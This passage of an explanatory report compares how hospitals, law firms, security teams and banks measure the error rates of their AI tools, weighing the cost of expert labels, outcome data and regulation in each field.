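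Work other than labeling also takes time. An audit of two models for fairness and reliability at Stanford took 115 hours of work spread over eight to ten months, according to Nigam Shah of Stanford, quoted in Scientific American. At the $180 an hour assumed for the hospital's doctors, that would be $20,700, or about $10,000 a model, though data scientists may well have done much of the work. A full-time employee could work 115 hours in three weeks, so the rest of the time presumably went on getting data, arranging access and waiting for people.

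Published costs of this kind are scarce. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*, a paper from October 2026, treats monitoring as a recurring service that needs its own staff. Its example is UW Health, a Wisconsin health system that used dashboards, a multidisciplinary governance group and weekly reviews. If a hospital counts this work as a general IT cost, managers can't see whether existing staff have time to do it.

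Free labels can also mislead. Suppose a model warns that a patient is developing sepsis, doctors give antibiotics early, and the patient recovers. The record then shows a warning with no sepsis, which looks like a false alarm. Effective treatment may therefore make the model look less accurate, so even with free labels, a hospital needs someone to read a sample of cases.

### Scans, where the radiologist has already written the answer

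Radiologists write a report on every scan, whether or not an AI has analyzed it. The American College of Radiology (ACR) uses those reports as labels in a national registry, Assess-AI. According to ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs*, each site submits the AI's results and the text of the reports, with almost all identifying details removed. A language model extracts from each report whether the radiologist found, for example, bleeding in the brain. The registry calculates how often the AI's results match the reports, and compares the site with similar ones and with national figures.

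The registry charges from $1,500 for the smallest practices to $12,500 for the largest, plus a $500 registration fee. The hospital could buy 25 of its $60 labels for $1,500. The registry is cheap because somebody has already paid for the radiologist's reading, as in Dunnmon and colleagues' work on training from reports.

ACR calls the extracted answers "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked them. Suppose an AI is wrong on 3% of scans and the language model misreads 2% of reports. If the reports are all correct and the two kinds of error are independent, the registry shows disagreement on about 4.9% of scans. Now suppose the radiologists saw the AI's results before writing their reports and adopted half of its mistakes. Disagreement falls to about 3.4%, which is close to the AI's true error rate only by coincidence. A site can investigate by having someone reread the scans,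 and DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* notes that the registry supports local review of the cases that disagree. However, reviewing only those cases would miss the mistakes that the AI and the radiologists share, because these are among the cases that agree.

Biopsies and follow-up scans can reveal some of those mistakes, but the results arrive late and mostly for patients already suspected of having the disease. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women screened for breast cancer have it, and the AI and the radiologist both catch the same 50. Biopsies confirm those 50 within weeks. The other ten cancers are found when the women develop symptoms or return for their next scan, perhaps two or three years later. Until then, the AI appears from the hospital's records to have caught every cancer, when it caught 83%. By the time the hospital learns the true figure, the vendor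 may have changed the model.

Radiologists with an interest in AI describe patchier monitoring than the registry's design suggests. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025) is based on interviews with 16 of them in spring 2024. Ten weren't monitoring their AI, because many of their projects were still in early testing. The group's usual method was to compare AI results with reports by hand, some time afterwards. The most common complaint was a lack of time and resources, and one radiologist had done the work "voluntarily without getting paid". Chow and colleagues looked for people who had published or spoken about AI or had experience of it, so ordinary departments were probably doing less.

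Several sites had tried to collect labels more cheaply by letting radiologists click to flag AI mistakes as they worked. An interviewee pointed out that people tend to click when the AI is wrong and not when it is right, and that some never click. The clicks can therefore help find interesting cases, but they can't be used to calculate an error rate.

Another way to save labels is to have other models check the results. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* describes a set of models that runs alongside a detector for bleeding in the brain and estimates how far to trust each result, without a radiologist's annotation. These estimates can warn a doctor about a doubtful scan, but they can't replace a measured error rate, because models that learned from similar scans may make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine graders did.

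Few sites have joined the registry so far. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*, published some time after the registry's launch in late 2024, reported that four health systems were fully connected and dozens more were signing contracts or setting up. The ACR now plans to put some pressure on facilities that use AI by accrediting them. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), it will start with ten pilot sites in early 2027 and assess whether facilities test each tool locally and monitor it continuously.

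### What the US regulator requires

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,600 AI medical devices, according to *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026). It mainly reviews evidence gathered before a device goes on sale. In January 2025 it proposed in draft guidance that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan" (quoted in HealthExec, *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

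*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites an analysis by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9% of FDA-approved healthcare AI models came with a plan for surveillance after release. Device makers must handle complaints and act on feedback under general quality rules, and industry groups argue in RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices* that these rules are enough. But manufacturers receive complaints only about errors that someone has noticed.

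The FDA also lets manufacturers agree with it in advance on a plan for future changes to a device. They can then make those changes without a new application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. This reduces paperwork, but the error rate a hospital has measured may be for a version that has since been replaced.

Two FDA contracts from late 2026 could eventually fill some of the gap. Under the first, which ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December, the organisation will track how AI devices perform in hospitals. According to Yesil, it will analyse at least 12 months of data and publish dashboards, but it is recruiting hospitals until March 2027, so results are a long way off. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) describes the second, under which Cognita will develop a panel of model graders for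 AI-written radiology reports and apply it to a million examinations, at $1.29 each. How far the grades can be trusted will depend on how many of them radiologists check.

### Drafted notes and advice

The hospital gets no free labels for its discharge assistant's drafts, and it is unclear whether any regulator wants the drafts labelled. If a draft fails to mention that the ward stopped a patient's blood pressure tablets, no biopsy or readmission code will reveal the omission.

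Hospitals are adopting such tools quickly. In 2024, 31.5% of US hospitals used generative AI inside their record system and another 24.7% planned to within a year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025*. The survey on local evaluation covers predictive models, so it doesn't show how many hospitals measure the error rate of AI-written notes.

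In August 2026, the FDA asked for views on generative AI devices and included monitoring after release among the topics of its discussion paper (FDA, 2026). According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper's approach would base risk on how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. At the same time, Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* describes the FDA as relaxing oversight of tools whose output a clinician can review independently. An assistant whose drafts a doctor reads and signs would seem to fit that description, if it counts as a medical device.

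That policy depends on doctors catching the errors when they review, and the doctors in the paediatric emergency trial missed most of the wrongly expanded abbreviations. Schabacker similarly points out that a hospital can require a clinician to look at each X-ray and still not know how often clinicians catch serious errors. To find out, the hospital would have to audit the reviewers, which again means buying labels.

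### Document review, where lawyers measure what they missed

In a US lawsuit, each side has to hand over the documents that bear on the dispute, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Since about 2010, lawyers have let software do most of the sorting, under the name technology-assisted review. It usually goes as follows:

1. Lawyers label some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a classifier learns from their labels.
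2. The classifier ranks the remaining documents. Lawyers label more of them, and the classifier learns again.
3. When further rounds turn up little that is new, the lawyers choose a cut-off and discard everything below it.
4. Lawyers read a random sample of the discarded documents and count the relevant ones.

The share of relevant documents in that last sample is called elusion. The lawyers use it to estimate recall, the proportion of all relevant documents that they found.

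Suppose a company has a million documents. The software discards 850,000, and lawyers confirm that 60,000 of the other 150,000 are relevant. They then read a sample of 2,400 discarded documents and find 12 relevant ones, so elusion is 0.5%. At that rate, the software missed about 4,250 relevant documents, and recall is 60,000/64,250, or 93%. Allowing for sampling error, the true recall could be from about 89% to 96.5%. At a minute a document and $141 an hour, reading the sample costs $5,640, while reading all the discarded documents would cost $2 million.

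A low elusion rate does not by itself show that the lawyers found most of the relevant documents. If they had confirmed only 5,000, the same 0.5% would mean they had found just 54% of the total. An opponent therefore has to ask for recall as well.

Courts accepted the method early. In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved it in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*, a case with about three million emails. Under the agreed protocol, the defendant's lawyers would read 2,399 randomly chosen documents from the discarded set and give the plaintiffs the results. The sample-size formula gives that number for a margin of error of two percentage points and an assumed proportion of 0.5, after a small finite population correction. Three years later, in *Rio Tinto v. Vale*, Peck called it "black letter law" that courts would let a party use such software if it wanted to.

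Part of the case for acceptance came from *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011). It used results from a 2009 research competition in which teams searched emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. On five topics, it compared the best software-assisted searches with reviews in which people read every document. The assisted searches found 77% of the relevant documents on average and the human reviewers found 59%, a difference that could have been due to chance. Precision, the share of selected documents that were relevant, was 85% for the assisted searches and 32% for the human reviewers, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In the assisted searches, people had to read only 1.9% of the documents.

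The software of 2009 is obsolete, but the sampling step works just as well for a language model that checks each document against written instructions, because the lawyers test the discarded documents regardless of how the software selected them. A language model may need few or no training labels, in which case the final sample accounts for most of the labelling cost. As with the hospital's test drafts, nobody should use that sample for tuning.

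Document review meets most of the adequacy test. The error rate is current and comes from the case at hand. A lawyer has to sign the response and certify that it was made after a reasonable inquiry, the opponent can challenge the result, and a judge can order a new search.

The weakest part is the reference standard. The lawyers who read the discarded documents usually work for the side that would rather not find any more, and they may not read carefully. If they recognised only 60% of the relevant documents in the sample, roughly the rate of Grossman and Cormack's human reviewers, the sample would have contained 20 relevant documents rather than the 12 they found, and recall would be 89% instead of 93%. The opponent could ask to see the sampled documents that contain nothing privileged and reread some of them.

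### Legal research and drafting, where opponents find the errors

Lawyers also use AI to find cases and draft arguments, but few outsiders ask for its error rate. The lawyer who signs a court filing vouches for it, and in 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to check AI output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. This provides oversight but not monitoring, as does a doctor's signature on a discharge summary.

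The public instead sees the failures that reach a judge. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023, two lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, and the court imposed a $5,000 penalty. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions worldwide that deal with material invented by AI. It held more than 500 decisions by November 2025, and the total will be well above that now.

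The count can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. It also favors errors that are easy to catch. An opponent can look up a citation in a minute and show that the case doesn't exist. Spotting that the AI has misread a real case takes a lawyer much longer, and the other side may argue that the reading is right. No opponent checks contracts or private advice, at least until a dispute arises years later.

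Researchers have measured the rate for some tools by paying for expert labels. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 questions to commercial legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024 and had people with legal training judge the answers. The tools made false statements, or cited sources that didn't support their claims, between 17% and 33% of the time. With about 200 questions, those figures have margins of error of five to seven percentage points. The researchers deliberately made some questions hard or gave them a false premise, so the tools might make fewer errors in ordinary research.

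Later results look more favourable. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three legal research tools with lawyers on about 200 questions, and all four scored higher overall than the lawyers. Both studies tested systems that vendors have since replaced, and neither used the work of any particular firm. By the adequacy test, a firm can use these studies to decide which tools to consider, but it would still need to measure its own error rate.

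If one research memo in ten contains a serious mistake, a law firm needs about 385 labelled memos to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. Having each memo read once, at an hour per memo and $141 an hour, would cost about $54,000, and a firm of ten lawyers may not write 385 memos in a year.

### Why law firms can't easily share labels

Twenty such firms could get the same precision by contributing about 20 memos each. Hospitals do something like this when they send scans to the ACR's registry, but it is harder for lawyers because memos and draft contracts contain what clients told them in confidence. Lawyers generally can't reveal this without the client's consent, and a client can lose the right to keep a privileged document from an opponent if the lawyer shows it to outsiders. Here the outsiders would be rival firms, which may well represent the client's competitors.

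Removing names protects privacy less in law than in medicine. The registry can drop nearly all of a patient's details, because "bleeding in the brain: yes" means the same for any patient. But whether a legal memo is right depends on the facts of the case, and the facts of a large merger or a public dispute identify the client even without names. If a program removes those facts, a second lawyer can no longer judge the memo.

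Firms could more safely pool questions of pure law, such as how long someone has to bring a certain kind of claim in Ohio. The answers come from public sources, and a shared set of these questions would measure how well a tool knows the law. It would miss errors in applying the law to a client's facts, which account for many serious mistakes. Vendors receive questions from many firms, but their contracts may forbid their staff to read them.

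### How far label cost explains the pattern

The price of labels does not determine who monitors. If it did, hospitals would measure their risk scores most thoroughly and lawyers would neglect the documents they discard. The prices below come from the examples above.

| Use of AI | Price of one label | Who outside the organisation presses for an error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital risk scores | Almost nothing | Hardly anyone |
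| AI that reads scans | Little, if a radiologist's report counts as the label | The ACR, from 2027, for facilities that seek accreditation |
| Discarded documents in a lawsuit | About $2.35 | The opponent and the judge |
| AI-drafted discharge summaries | $60 | Hardly anyone |
| Legal research memos | $141 | Hardly anyone |

Lawyers buy thousands of labels for discarded documents, while many hospitals leave free labels unused. Outside pressure seems to explain this difference better than price does, since even cheap labels often go unused when no one demands monitoring. Price still matters because it seems to affect whether such a demand is reasonable. A judge can reasonably ask for a $5,640 sample but might hesitate to ask for one that costs ten times as much.

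Regulation could explain why monitoring in hospitals is weak overall, since the FDA's guidance on it is still a draft. But it doesn't explain well why hospitals differ. For-profit and government-owned hospitals answer to the same FDA, yet 81% of for-profit hospitals monitored all or most of their models, compared with 48% of government-owned ones. Money, staff and membership of a large chain are more likely reasons for the differences.

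Courts penalise invented citations, so lawyers have good reason to look for them. They have less reason to look for wrong readings of real cases, which rarely lead to a penalty. Liability also doesn't require anyone to track an error rate. In medicine, harm is so hard to trace to a bad draft that fear of a lawsuit probably does little to encourage monitoring.

The evidence on vendors is mixed. Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to evaluate them, according to MedTech Dive, and one of the radiologists interviewed by Chow and colleagues had a vendor that offered no help with monitoring. Hospitals' own rules also prevented some vendors from getting the patient data they needed. But 80% of hospitals that used the leading record system had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy, compared with 52% of those on other systems. A large vendor may make evaluation easier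 by supplying the tools for it, or its customers may be richer.

Label cost is a much better explanation for the lack of monitoring of AI-written notes and legal memos, but it occurs together with a lack of outside pressure, so their effects are hard to separate. The ACR's accreditation could help separate them for scans. The registry has already made labels cheap, and few sites had joined it when monitoring was optional. If many more join once their accreditation depends on monitoring, then the cost of labels wasn't what held them back.

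## Monitoring in security and finance, where outcomes supply some labels

Banks and security teams get some labels from outcomes instead of buying them, such as when a cardholder disputes a payment, a borrower stops repaying, or a program crashes as predicted in a bug report. A large bank may collect thousands of these labels a month at little cost. But many arrive late, and most cover only the cases somebody acted on.

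Card disputes come in over several weeks, so a bank that counts them too early will underestimate fraud. It can correct for this if the delay is stable. Suppose 60% of disputes usually arrive within 30 days of the payment. If customers have disputed 300 of one week's payments after 30 days, the bank can expect about 500 disputes in total. If fraudsters then target customers who rarely check their statements, disputes will come in later, and fraud will appear to have fallen when it hasn't.

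Borrowers can take years to default. If most defaults come in the second and third years of a loan, a lender that replaces its model every year never knows the full error rate of the model it is using. Missed payments in the first few months can serve as an early label, but some borrowers who miss one catch up, and others default after paying on time at first.

### Cases that nobody follows up

A security team that dismisses an alert doesn't find out whether it was an attack, and a lender that refuses an applicant doesn't find out whether that person would have repaid. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail decisions, where nobody learns how a defendant kept in jail would have behaved if released. It also cites research showing that tests on approved loan applicants misstate a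 credit model's accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples in medical testing, hiring and financial auditing.

Suppose a company's AI sorts 10,000 security alerts a month, of which 500 are attacks. It passes 800 alerts to analysts and dismisses the rest:

| AI's decision | Alerts | Attacks | False alarms | Does an analyst label them? |
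|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to an analyst | 800 | 400 | 400 | Yes |
| Dismissed | 9,200 | 100 | 9,100 | No |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 9,500 | |

The AI is wrong on 5% of alerts and has missed a fifth of the attacks, but the available labels suggest that it is wrong half the time and has missed none. The labels can also make a worse version look better. If an update escalates only 500 alerts, of which 350 are attacks, the share of correct escalations rises from 50% to 70%, but the AI misses 150 attacks instead of 100.

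### What it costs to fill the gaps

The company can have analysts investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts. Suppose each check takes half an hour and costs $36. With 300 checks, for $10,800, the analysts would probably find about three attacks, so the AI's true catch rate could be from 60% to 95%. Narrowing that range to between 73% and 88% takes about 1,400 checks and $50,400, more than the $28,800 the company spends on the 800 alerts the AI passes on.

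Ordinary triage is also too inaccurate for this job. By Begimher and colleagues' figures, experienced analysts dismiss only 70% to 80% of false alarms. In a sample of 300 dismissed alerts, they would label about 74 false alarms as attacks, along with three real ones. Investigating those 77 alerts more thoroughly, at four hours each, would add about $22,000.

A lender has to make a loan to get the label. Suppose its model predicts that 20% of refused applicants would default, and the lender approves 200 of them at random. If 40% default at a loss of $3,000 each, and the others each bring in $600 of interest, the experiment costs $168,000, or $840 a label, compared with the hospital's $60. The lender learns that the true default rate is between about 33% and 47%, far above the 20% the model predicted. If the model had been right, the same loans would have cost $24,000.

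The experiment also harms borrowers who default, leaving them with debts and a damaged credit record. The lender could limit the harm by approving only small loans, or only applicants just below its cut-off, but it would then learn little about the riskiest applicants. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) studies how a lender should learn whom to accept when only the loans it makes produce labels.

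Statistical correction requires no new loans. The simplest method gives extra weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones, but it fails if loan officers refused people for reasons that aren't in the records, such as evasive answers in an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this situation and can get a single figure from the data only by assuming that recorded details account for which cases have labels, and that every kind of case had some chance of getting one.

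De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that even complete records may not be enough. For example, if every officer refuses applicants with a recent bankruptcy, there are no approved applicants of that kind to give extra weight to. The paper suggests using experts' decisions to fill in the missing outcomes where experts are consistent. However, a model trained this way could copy any prejudice the experts share.

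Differences between officers can supply some of the missing information, an approach that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops. Suppose applicants reach one of two officers more or less at random. The lenient officer approves 80% of applicants, and 8% of those borrowers default. The strict officer approves 60%, and 5% default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, the extra 20% of applicants account for the difference:

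default rate of the extra applicants = (0.80 × 8% − 0.60 × 5%) / 0.20 = 17%

The lender gets this estimate at no extra cost, but it still doesn't know whether the 20% of applicants whom both officers refuse would have repaid. If it replaces the officers with an AI that applies one cut-off to everybody, it also loses the variation between officers that made the estimate possible.

### Security labels that a test can settle

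A computer can check the answers to some security questions. If someone reports that an input crashes a program, a tester can run that input on an isolated copy to see whether it does. This test doesn't need a panel of experts, and anyone can repeat it. But an expert still has to judge whether the crash matters for security.

A test can reproduce a problem without showing that it is a vulnerability, as happened with curl, a data-transfer program with perhaps thirty billion installations. *curl on OSS-Scanner*, by the project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes 45 claimed vulnerabilities that an automated scanner run by Anthropic reported in November 2026. Each report included a way to reproduce the problem. The people who maintain the code judged only five (11%) to be vulnerabilities and another 36 to be ordinary bugs. Of the other four reports, three weren't about bugs, and one recommended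 replacing correct code with code that would have created the flaw described in the report.

The 11% partly reflects the maintainers' rules. They had recently tightened the criteria for a low-severity vulnerability, because many AI reports depend on combinations of settings that nobody is likely to use. Under the old rules, more of the 45 would probably have counted. The same scanner also found one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time.

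Severity is even harder to settle with a test. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how outside security firms checked 1,752 flaws that Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually skilled at finding them, had rated high or critical. The firms confirmed that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and of high or critical severity. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* covers 27 published flaws from the same effort. The model's severity rating differed from the later one in 14 cases and was too high in 13 of those, and only one of its eight "critical" ratings was upheld.

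In one of those cases, the model described an attacker taking control of other users' tasks on a server. The maintainers scored the flaw 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. That requirement depends on how people run the software, which is hard to tell from the code. Help Net Security's figures come from Echo, which sells security products, but maintainers and independent scorers made the downgrades.

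Large training datasets often skip this kind of expert check. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) found that 20% to 71% of the vulnerability labels in datasets of real code were wrong. Many such datasets mark all the code changed by a security fix as vulnerable, although a fix often changes harmless code too. Malware labels often come from antivirus programs. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) followed 65 of these programs for a year and found that some groups gave strongly correlated labels, so ten matching verdicts may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent ones, as with Kohli's model graders.

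Most alerts from a company's own network need an analyst's review, and frequent false alarms make people less careful. GitHub's *Making secret scanning more trustworthy*, about a tool that looks for exposed passwords in code, notes that when alerts are noisy, developers trust them less and take longer to fix real problems.

### Flaws found faster than people can check them

In 2026 AI became so good at finding flaws that checking them became the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) calls human review "the rate limiting step" on its public dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's November figures with the May figures from Help Net Security. The November figures cover all Claude models, so some of the growth may come from a wider count.

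| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Over those months, the list of possible flaws grew more than three times as fast as the number reviewed. The firms checked about 27 a day. At that rate, they would need more than three years to clear the remaining 31,590, even if the models found nothing new. The number reported in November includes 3,225 findings that Anthropic sent to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them.

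The firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed, whereas curl's maintainers accepted 11% as vulnerabilities. Much of this gap probably comes from definitions. Anthropic counts a flaw as confirmed even if the project doesn't try to defend against it or someone had already reported it. If ordinary bugs count too, 91% of the curl reports were correct. A buyer who sees only the 94% could greatly overestimate how many serious vulnerabilities the tool will find.

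The 94% figure also comes from selectively labelled cases. Anthropic gives priority to flaws that look serious, and Echo warns that the reviewed cases are unlikely to be a random sample. If around 90% of the findings are real, the firms would need to check about 385 of them, chosen at random, to estimate the accuracy of the whole list to within three percentage points. They have already reviewed more than 16 times that many, so choosing cases at random would have given them a usable error rate without more labour.

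Each security report a software project receives needs a label, which a maintainer has to produce. In *The pressure* (May 2026), Stenberg reports that curl was receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He had to verify each claim, judge its importance, work out when the flaw appeared, fix it and write a public explanation. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg says that assessing an issue takes "hours to days". At six hours each, assessing one report a day would take about 2,200 hours a year, more than a full-time job.

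Stenberg says that invented reports had almost disappeared at curl by spring 2026, but that better, more convincing reports take longer to assess. Other projects still struggle with poor reports. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey in which large projects suffered most from low-quality AI material and their maintainers named burnout as their top concern.

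Stenberg quotes an example from the security vendor Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would take engineers 1,780 hours and cost $128,000. Labeling a finding by hand would therefore cost about 400 times as much as generating it. Contrast Security has an interest in making raw AI scans look expensive, but its half-hour estimate is too low if maintainers really need hours per report.

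One response is to check findings before maintainers see them. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. This moves the cost of checking to companies that can afford it. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, doubts in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that outsiders can help unless the maintainers already trust them. He argues that maintainers can now run the same models themselves, so a stranger's unverified report saves them little work.

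curl chose to spread the work. Since 26 October 2026, it has asked people to report minor vulnerabilities in public, where anyone can comment on the assessment. Stenberg expects the same amount of work per report but hopes more people will share it. The drawback is that attackers can see the flaws earlier, so curl still handles serious ones in private.

Security teams usually have people with a duty to act, but their error rates rarely meet the adequacy test from the previous section. They have good labels for the alerts and flaws they investigate and hardly any for the rest. A team could fix this by regularly checking a random sample, but that would take time from the same overloaded analysts.

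### Card fraud, money laundering and financial advice

Card fraud detection comes closest to being adequately monitored. Suppose customers make a million payments in a month, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and the bank's model blocks 2,000 payments, including 600 of the fraudulent ones. Customers later dispute the 400 fraudulent payments that went through. The bank therefore learns how much fraud the model missed, which the security team in the earlier example couldn't do.

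A bank lacks labels for the payments it blocked, since nobody disputes a payment that never went through. It can get them by texting the cardholder, which costs a few cents and usually settles within minutes whether the payment was genuine. Some labels will still be wrong, because people dispute purchases they have forgotten and overlook small thefts. But the bank gets a current error rate on its own customers' payments, and someone there will normally act on it because fraud costs money.

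A bank can't text customers to check whether it is right to suspect them of money laundering. US law forbids it to tell customers that it has reported them, and a launderer would deny the laundering anyway. The bank sends its report to the government and seldom hears whether it was useful. The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for US banks, surveyed 19 banks for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In a year, they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 reports of suspicious activity. A median of about 4% of the reports led to any follow-up from law enforcement.

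A report may be right even if the police don't respond, since they may lack the time to pursue it or may use it years later in another case. The survey also put the banks' yearly spending on money-laundering and sanctions rules at about $2.4 billion, or $150 per alert. That figure overstates the price of a label because the spending covered much more than reviewing alerts, but the banks still spent a great deal without learning how often they were right.

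In practice, the reference standard is an analyst's opinion. An AI trained on past verdicts learns which customers analysts tend to find suspicious, and testing it against more of these verdicts can't show whether the analysts were right. Banks can plant invented transactions that follow known laundering patterns and count how many the AI catches, but this doesn't test for patterns nobody has thought of. They can also review a sample of cases that scored just below the alert threshold. These cases are the most likely to contain missed laundering, so the error rate in the sample doesn't apply to all the cases the AI didn't flag.

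Banks have a duty to report suspicion, so senior investigators with the full file can judge whether a dismissed alert should have been reported, even if nobody ever proves a crime. If 10% of dismissed alerts deserved a report, the bank would need 385 labels to estimate that rate to within three percentage points. At $75 an hour, having two investigators each spend an hour on every case would cost about $58,000. A bank that spends millions on compliance could afford that, but the estimate would only be as good as the investigators' judgement.

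The outcome of financial advice is a misleading measure of its quality, because careful advice can lose money and reckless advice can make it. If an AI's share recommendations beat the market 55% of the time, a bank would need about 385 independent recommendations, and would have to wait for each to play out, before it could distinguish that record from a coin toss. Even then, the results wouldn't show whether the advice suited the client's age and savings. The bank therefore has to buy expert judgement, which *EuroExec* showed to be slow and disputed for business questions.

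### The rules for bank models

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It replaced SR 11-7, a 2011 letter that had for years been the main US guidance on bank models, and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

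The new text describes monitoring that is close to adequate. A bank compares a model's outputs with what later happened, which the text calls "outcomes analysis". It also monitors whether changes in customers or markets have made the model less accurate, and considers adjusting or rebuilding a model that falls outside its limits. People with enough expertise, independence and standing to force a change should examine each model critically. The same principles apply to models bought from a vendor.

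But the guidance is limited in force and scope. It is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators won't criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or broken laws. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. SR 11-7 was written before such systems existed. The guidance therefore covers a large bank's card-fraud model but not a generative AI assistant that drafts its money-laundering reports.

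OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examiners published on 4 November, partly fills that gap. "Super intelligence" is the US government's current name for AI. The framework includes performance monitoring and testing among 16 areas that examiners may consider, and suggests stronger controls where failure would do more harm. For example, a simple agent that can move money may need more control than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. However, Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that the framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks.

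Bank examiners are asking more questions about AI while their power to criticise banks shrinks. PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relays a Reuters report that regulators now raise AI in routine examinations. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, have their own list of questions and risk tiers. But in August, the OCC (2026) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation issued a rule that puts material financial risks ahead of concerns about process and documentation. A missing error rate could easily count as a process problem until it causes a loss. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to drop such limits on examiners.

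Small banks also face lighter checks on money laundering. Since February 2026, examiners of banks with up to $30 billion in assets have been able to rely more on a bank's own independent testing if it is satisfactory, as FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination* explains. This saves work but makes the quality of that testing more important.

The UK rules cover AI. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set them out in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023). According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*, the principles apply to any technology but deliberately include points that matter for AI. They cover only banks with permission to use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold, so many smaller lenders fall outside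 them. In April 2026 the PRA extended the principles to those banks' stress-testing models, according to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*.

The PRA discussed AI with 21 firms in October 2025 (PRA, 2025). According to Jaywing's *The PRA's AI roundtable*, the regulator had found that firms weren't applying several core principles consistently, especially to AI models that are opaque or change quickly. Jaywing, a consultancy, advises banks on these rules, so it has a reason to stress the gaps. The PRA has also raised concerns about older kinds of model. In September 2025 it told banks that the risk from their loan-loss models remained elevated, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *PRA Dear CFO letter thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 ECL* (2025).

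Banks publish little about what compliance costs. The Stanford audit took about 58 hours for each hospital model. If a bank spent that long every year on each of 500 models, it would need about 15 full-time staff. A large bank can afford that, but a small one with 50 models would need one or two specialists it may not have.

Neither country's rules set a sample size or a maximum error rate. The rules help most with the last part of the adequacy test, because they encourage banks to name someone who must act on a bad result. They can't supply the labels, so a bank could follow them and still not know how often its money-laundering model was wrong.

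### How much outcome labels explain

Comparing uses of AI within one bank holds the regulator roughly constant. Banks face heavier and more specific legal duties on money laundering than on card fraud, yet they can measure their fraud models far better. The EU's AI Act classes credit scoring as high-risk but exempts fraud detection. Regulation therefore can't be the main reason fraud models are easier to monitor.

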